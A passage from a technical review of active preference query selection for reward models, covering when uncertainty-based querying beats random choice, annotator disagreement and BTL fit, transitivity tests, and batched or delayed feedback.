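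Even a rule that uses epistemic uncertainty can fail if the estimate is poor. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random choice of queries under five ways of estimating uncertainty, judging them by how well the model predicted preferences. Active choice was clearly better with ensembles, the Laplace approximation and one sampling method. It was not clearly better with dropout, which is unsurprising because dropout's uncertainty need not shrink as answers accumulate. Active choice only matched random choice with the fifth method, which the paper proposes.

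### What produces the gains

The variety of the responses matters more than their number. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, the DPO gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, the gain was 9.0. A lack of variety may also explain why Oh, Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from selecting large predicted differences. Their candidates all came from the same model, so the real differences in quality were probably small.

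Predictions must also be accurate enough to find those differences. Selecting the largest predicted gap did worse than the D-optimal designs in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where the reward model learned from scratch. *ActiveUltraFeedback* built its uncertainty estimates on an existing reward model, so its predictions were useful from the start, but part of its saving depends on comparisons that others had already collected.

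A larger pool or budget does not necessarily help. Shen and colleagues doubled the number of prompts per round from 500 to 1,000 and found little change, though the number of candidate pairs stayed at 20,000. The choice of selection rule should matter most when the budget covers only a small part of the pool, because every rule ends up with the same data once the learner has labelled the whole pool. The DPO results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are consistent with this, because the gap-seeking rules gained most of their advantage within the first 10,000 comparisons.

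None of these studies isolates the effect of label noise. Asghari and colleagues drew random answers from the BTL model, while the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives the same pair the same answer every time. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should help more when answers are noisy, so a test with consistent judges may underestimate how much it helps with human annotators.

It is harder to say how much of the gains is due to uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, larger quality gaps between paired responses account for most of the DPO gain. MaxMin uses no uncertainty estimate and did slightly better than DRTS and DeltaUCB, although it needs the judge to score all 30 responses. Without its uncertainty term, DeltaUCB would pair the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested confidence multipliers of 1 and 2 but not 0, so it is unclear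 whether the uncertainty term helps at all.

Diversity seems to explain much of the advantage of D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Their basic version considers only the current batch, and earlier duels affect it only through the retrained model. A second version adds the information from all earlier duels, as a width does, but both versions beat the other rules. The design did worse without the factor p(1 − p), so spreading duels across different directions was not enough.

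The experiment by Asghari and colleagues is the best evidence for choosing queries by uncertainty. Its candidates all come from the current model, so they differ less in quality than those of 30 separate models. To measure how much uncertainty contributes, they would need to report how many comparisons their rule saves over random pairs in the same online method, and over pairs chosen only because their embeddings are far apart.

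## Whether human answers and training goals fit the theorems

The bandit theorems show that a rule has sublinear regret under certain assumptions, which suggests that it is a good way to choose human queries for a reward model. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their confidence theorem, calling it "a theoretical guarantee on the quality of the learned reward model".

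The theorem bounds the error in a predicted utility gap by a multiple of the width, plus a small term for the network approximation. It therefore guarantees accuracy only where earlier duels have made the width small, and only for the responses that were available during those duels. Even with a wide enough network and good features, it assumes that every answer comes from a single utility through the BTL model.

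### When annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, it found that annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. These rates alone don't contradict the BTL model. If a response has an 88% chance of winning, four independent answers will be split about 40% of the time.

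The reasons for the disagreements are stronger evidence. In samples that the researchers classified by hand, factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses influenced only 14% in one sample and 24% in the other.

People also contradict their own earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Under the BTL model, a win rate of 80% gives this level of agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So some of the disagreement is the random noise that the theorems assume, and some reflects stable differences in taste.

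If annotators' preferences differ in stable ways, their pooled answers don't fit the BTL model, even if each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose that 60% of annotators give responses A, B and C utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other 40% give them utilities of 0, 4 and 2. The last column of the table shows the best BTL fit to equal numbers of duels on the three pairs.

| Pair | Win rate, 60% group | Win rate, 40% group | Pooled win rate | Gap implied by pooled rate | Fitted gap |
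|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 2% | 54% | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| A over C | 98% | 12% | 64% | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| B over C | 88% | 88% | 88% | 2.00 | 1.28 |

No utility reproduces the pooled win rates, because the gaps of 0.14 between A and B and 2.00 between B and C would put A and C 2.14 apart, but their gap is 0.56. The fit ranks B first, although A wins most of its duels against B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled fit to random pairs always ranks options by their Borda counts, or average win rates. Here these are 67% for B and 59% for A, excluding duels of an option against itself. B also has the higher mean utility in this example, but the paper shows that rankings by Borda count and by mean utility can differ.

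As duels accumulate, the interval for the gap between A and B shrinks to zero width around −0.25. This value is a compromise, produced by the learner's own queries, between a gap of 2 for one group and −4 for the other. A narrow interval therefore shows how precisely the learner has estimated that compromise, not how strongly anyone prefers either response.

The query rule affects which response the model ranks highest, as well as how fast it learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with unlimited data the BTL fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example, MR-LPF would discard C after an early batch because C clearly loses to B. It would then start a new data set, duel A against B, estimate a gap of 0.14 and,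 given enough duels, recommend A. Querying random pairs would instead lead to B.

The best solution is to include the annotator's identity in the context. Each person can then have a separate utility and the theorems apply again, though the learner needs more duels because the function has more arguments. When the annotator is unknown, a model can predict a distribution of utilities for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues used such a model to detect conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in a public dataset that mixes the two goals. Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on all the annotators' answers in their two datasets, including pairs on which people agreed. These models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one. For a learner that doesn't know who is answering, the spread of predicted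 utilities is aleatoric, so it is not a reason to query a pair again.

### Cycles and near-copies

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent all majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The two-group example has no cycle, and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would represent its majorities correctly. The BTL fit still gets one majority wrong, so the absence of cycles is not enough to justify the BTL model.

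Cycles seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of human and animal choices in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people faced each choice among artworks, brands or gambles 15 times. Most participants, including all those with ventromedial frontal damage, made choices consistent with a probabilistic model of transitive preference.

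The BTL model requires more than transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked both conditions on a selection of human sushi rankings. Every triple of items was transitive, but only 69% met the stricter condition. Sampling error may explain some of the failures.

Even ordinary transitivity is hard to verify in a new dataset. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests start by assuming transitivity, so failing to reject it is not evidence that it holds. Toyoda's test instead starts by assuming that transitivity fails. For three items with observed win rates of 60% in a consistent order, it needs about 105 comparisons per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level, while the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*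 have three to five.

A different violation appears when two options are very similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Overall, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the BTL model predicts. The paper attributes this to shared noise. If a reader's reaction to one answer also applies to its near-copy, the reaction cancels out, and the vote depends only on the few details in which the answers differ.

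Reward models often learn from pairs of responses by the same language model, which are even more alike. The effect would make some close pairs easier to judge than their fitted gap suggests. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because Chatbot Arena scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Their correction for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, which suggests BTL rankings are more trustworthy than BTL gaps. That helps a learner that only needs to find the best response, but confidence intervals for utility gaps also require the right scale.

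Violations that involve a third option matter less within a duel, because a duel shows only two responses. One example is the decoy effect, which *DeepHalo* (2026) defines as a clearly inferior option making the option that dominates it more attractive. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) criticises the assumption that third options are irrelevant, but concedes that the resulting flaw is not pronounced when a reward model is fitted to pairs, as is usual. A third option can still change a pooled fit, as C does in the two-group example. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a tuned policy chose the majority's favourite when the data contained two options, but switched almost entirely to the other of those two when the data included a third.

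### Bad responses that the learner stops querying

Even if the BTL model is exactly right, low regret and an accurate reward model are different goals. Suppose a language model answers a medical question correctly 1% of the time, and otherwise gives a vague or a dangerous answer with equal probability. The vague answer is 3 units worse than the correct one, and the dangerous answer is 8 units worse. The learner compares each with the correct answer in ten duels. With probability 61%, both lose all ten, so the reward model assigns them the same utility, say 4 units below the correct answer.

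The learner now eliminates both bad answers and has zero regret from then on. It never duels them against each other, although a single such duel would reveal the worse one with probability 99.3%. That duel would have an average regret of 5.5, the highest of any pair of different answers.

Developers usually tune a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting behaviour. With a standard penalty of strength 1 for departing from that behaviour, the optimal model gives each response its starting probability times e^reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table compares tuning on the fitted utilities with tuning on the true ones.

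| Answer | True utility | Fitted utility | Starting probability | Tuned on fitted utility | Tuned on true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1% | 36% | 29% |
| Vague | −3 | −4 | 49.5% | 32% | 71% |
| Dangerous | −8 | −4 | 49.5% | 32% | 0.5% |

The learner found the best answer and stopped losing utility, yet its reward model leads to a dangerous answer about a third of the time. The error would do no harm if the developer returned the highest-scoring of these three answers, but tuning depends on the whole reward function and may also produce responses that nobody has compared.

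One reply is that annotation needs a different objective from cumulative regret. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study pure exploration, in which only the final policy counts. Their method starts from existing comparisons, which may be biased, and adds new queries. They bound its simple regret, averaged over a prior. For Neural-ADB, Verma and colleagues instead bound the largest gap, across prompts, between the best response and the one the learned policy chooses. Neither objective penalizes comparing two bad answers more than any other query. But both still reward only finding the best response, which the learner in the example has already done.

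Scoring bad responses accurately requires narrow intervals for every pair that matters in tuning. The widest-pair rule comes closest to this because it narrows the intervals for all pairs in its option set. In the example, it would soon compare the vague answer with the dangerous one if their embeddings differ. Such a rule may therefore suit reward modelling, even though the similar maximum-information rule had the highest regret in most of Pásztor and colleagues' tests.

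The comparisons also have to be relevant to the responses that the reward model will later score. Pukdee and colleagues measure this relevance as connectivity, which is low if two possible utilities can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still differ on the test responses. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many safety comparisons, reached 74.0% accuracy, and the one trained on SHP reached 78.4%. The HH-RLHF model predicted larger gaps, but SHP had nearly five times the connectivity. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82.2%, with intermediate connectivity and the largest gaps. This pattern fits the theory that connectivity and gap size both matter, though four datasets are too few to establish a general law.

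### Active rules against random choice

An upper bound limits how badly a querying rule can do, but it doesn't show that the rule beats another. Random querying has upper bounds too. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the utility belongs to the assumed class, the error of a model fitted to independently drawn pairs shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on connectivity. When they redesigned the sampling distribution to raise connectivity, accuracy improved over uniform sampling only if the utility gaps were large enough.

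Cumulative regret can't settle the comparison either, because random querying has linear regret simply from continuing to show people bad responses. A fair test would fit the same model to T random duels and to T actively chosen ones, and compare the two final models. To prove that active choice is better, a theorem must give a lower bound on the final error under random choice that exceeds an upper bound for the active rule, on the same problems with the same budget. Known lower bounds of order d√T apply to every rule, so they don't show that random choice is worse.

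In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound for learners that choose prompts at random. Their example has N prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a linear utility with two features. The feature difference, better minus worse, is (1, 0) for N − 1 ordinary prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for one odd prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's utility is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

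If the learner samples far fewer than N prompts, it will probably miss the odd prompt. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), so the better response almost always wins. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature, so it chooses the wrong response to the odd prompt. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 random duels, the probability of this error is at least 98%, and the loss on that prompt is 11.5.

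Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), selects the pair with the widest interval across all prompts. After one duel on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the widest interval, so APO queries it next. Das and colleagues prove that APO's worst gap shrinks like √(κ/T). But in the example κ is about N, which makes √(κ/T) equal to 10 before the bound's other factors are included. The bound is probably too weak to show APO's clear advantage there.

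The separation is cleaner if α is fixed at 4 and the weights are fitted with the usual penalty on their size. With α at 4, the better response leads by 2 on every prompt and κ is only 9.5. A random learner that misses the odd prompt leaves the second weight at zero and gets that prompt wrong. Its loss there stays at 2 however many ordinary prompts it sees, while APO's bound becomes small with enough prompts.

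This advantage applies to the worst prompt; averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the original loss of 11.5 is only about 0.0001. The advantage also depends on how rare the odd prompt is. If 1% of prompts had the unusual feature difference, 1,000 random duels would include about ten of them. So the theorem supports active choice when rare prompts matter and common ones provide little information about them. It doesn't show that active choice improves a typical reward model; the evidence for that is experimental.

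### Batches, late answers and fixed pools

Most of the theorems assume the learner sees each answer before choosing the next duel. According to Das and colleagues, most developers instead sample prompts at random, generate a pair of responses for each and send all the pairs to annotators. An active learner would probably have to work in large batches too.

The gradient-ellipsoid intervals stay valid in this setting because their proof allows any query rule that depends only on the past. Their width must depend only on duels whose answers have arrived. Late answers don't affect validity if the delay depends only on the pair. But if people take longer when they choose the longer response, the early answers favour short responses, and the noise no longer has mean zero.

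A rule that waits for answers before updating uses old confidence widths, so the regret proofs need one more step. When the features are fixed, a standard determinant inequality bounds the old widths at √2 times the current ones, as long as the determinant of I + K/λ has at most doubled since the last update. A learner can therefore refit the model only when the determinant doubles, which raises its regret bound by a factor of at most √2. For 10,000 duels with Γ(T) = 50, it would refit at most about 144 times. Fixed-size batches don't have this guarantee, because a large first batch can increase the determinant by much more than a factor of two.

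MR-LPF works with much larger batches. It needs five batches for 10,000 duels and chooses the duels in each batch without using that batch's answers, so a late answer delays only the next elimination. The widest-pair rule can choose all its queries in advance if its widths use fixed features and the worst-case κ. APO is less able to choose queries in advance because its widths also depend on the fitted utility.

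The guarantees for neural networks are weaker in this respect because the theorems for NDB-UCB and Neural-ADB assume retraining after every answer. Verma, Dai and colleagues suggest a batched version of NDB-UCB to save computing time but don't prove a bound for it. A later paper adapts the method to delayed answers. The doubling schedule should carry over to a sufficiently wide network with small corrections, but not to one whose features change during retraining.

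In one test, Verma, Dai and colleagues had ChatGPT write a fixed pool of 50 responses to each prompt and let their algorithms choose among them. Regret then measures the loss relative to the best of those 50, so it can be zero even when all 50 are poor. NDB-UCB's theorem allows a new pool in every round, which suits a language model that improves during training, but MR-LPF's does not. Neither theorem covers responses that the language model first writes after the last comparison.
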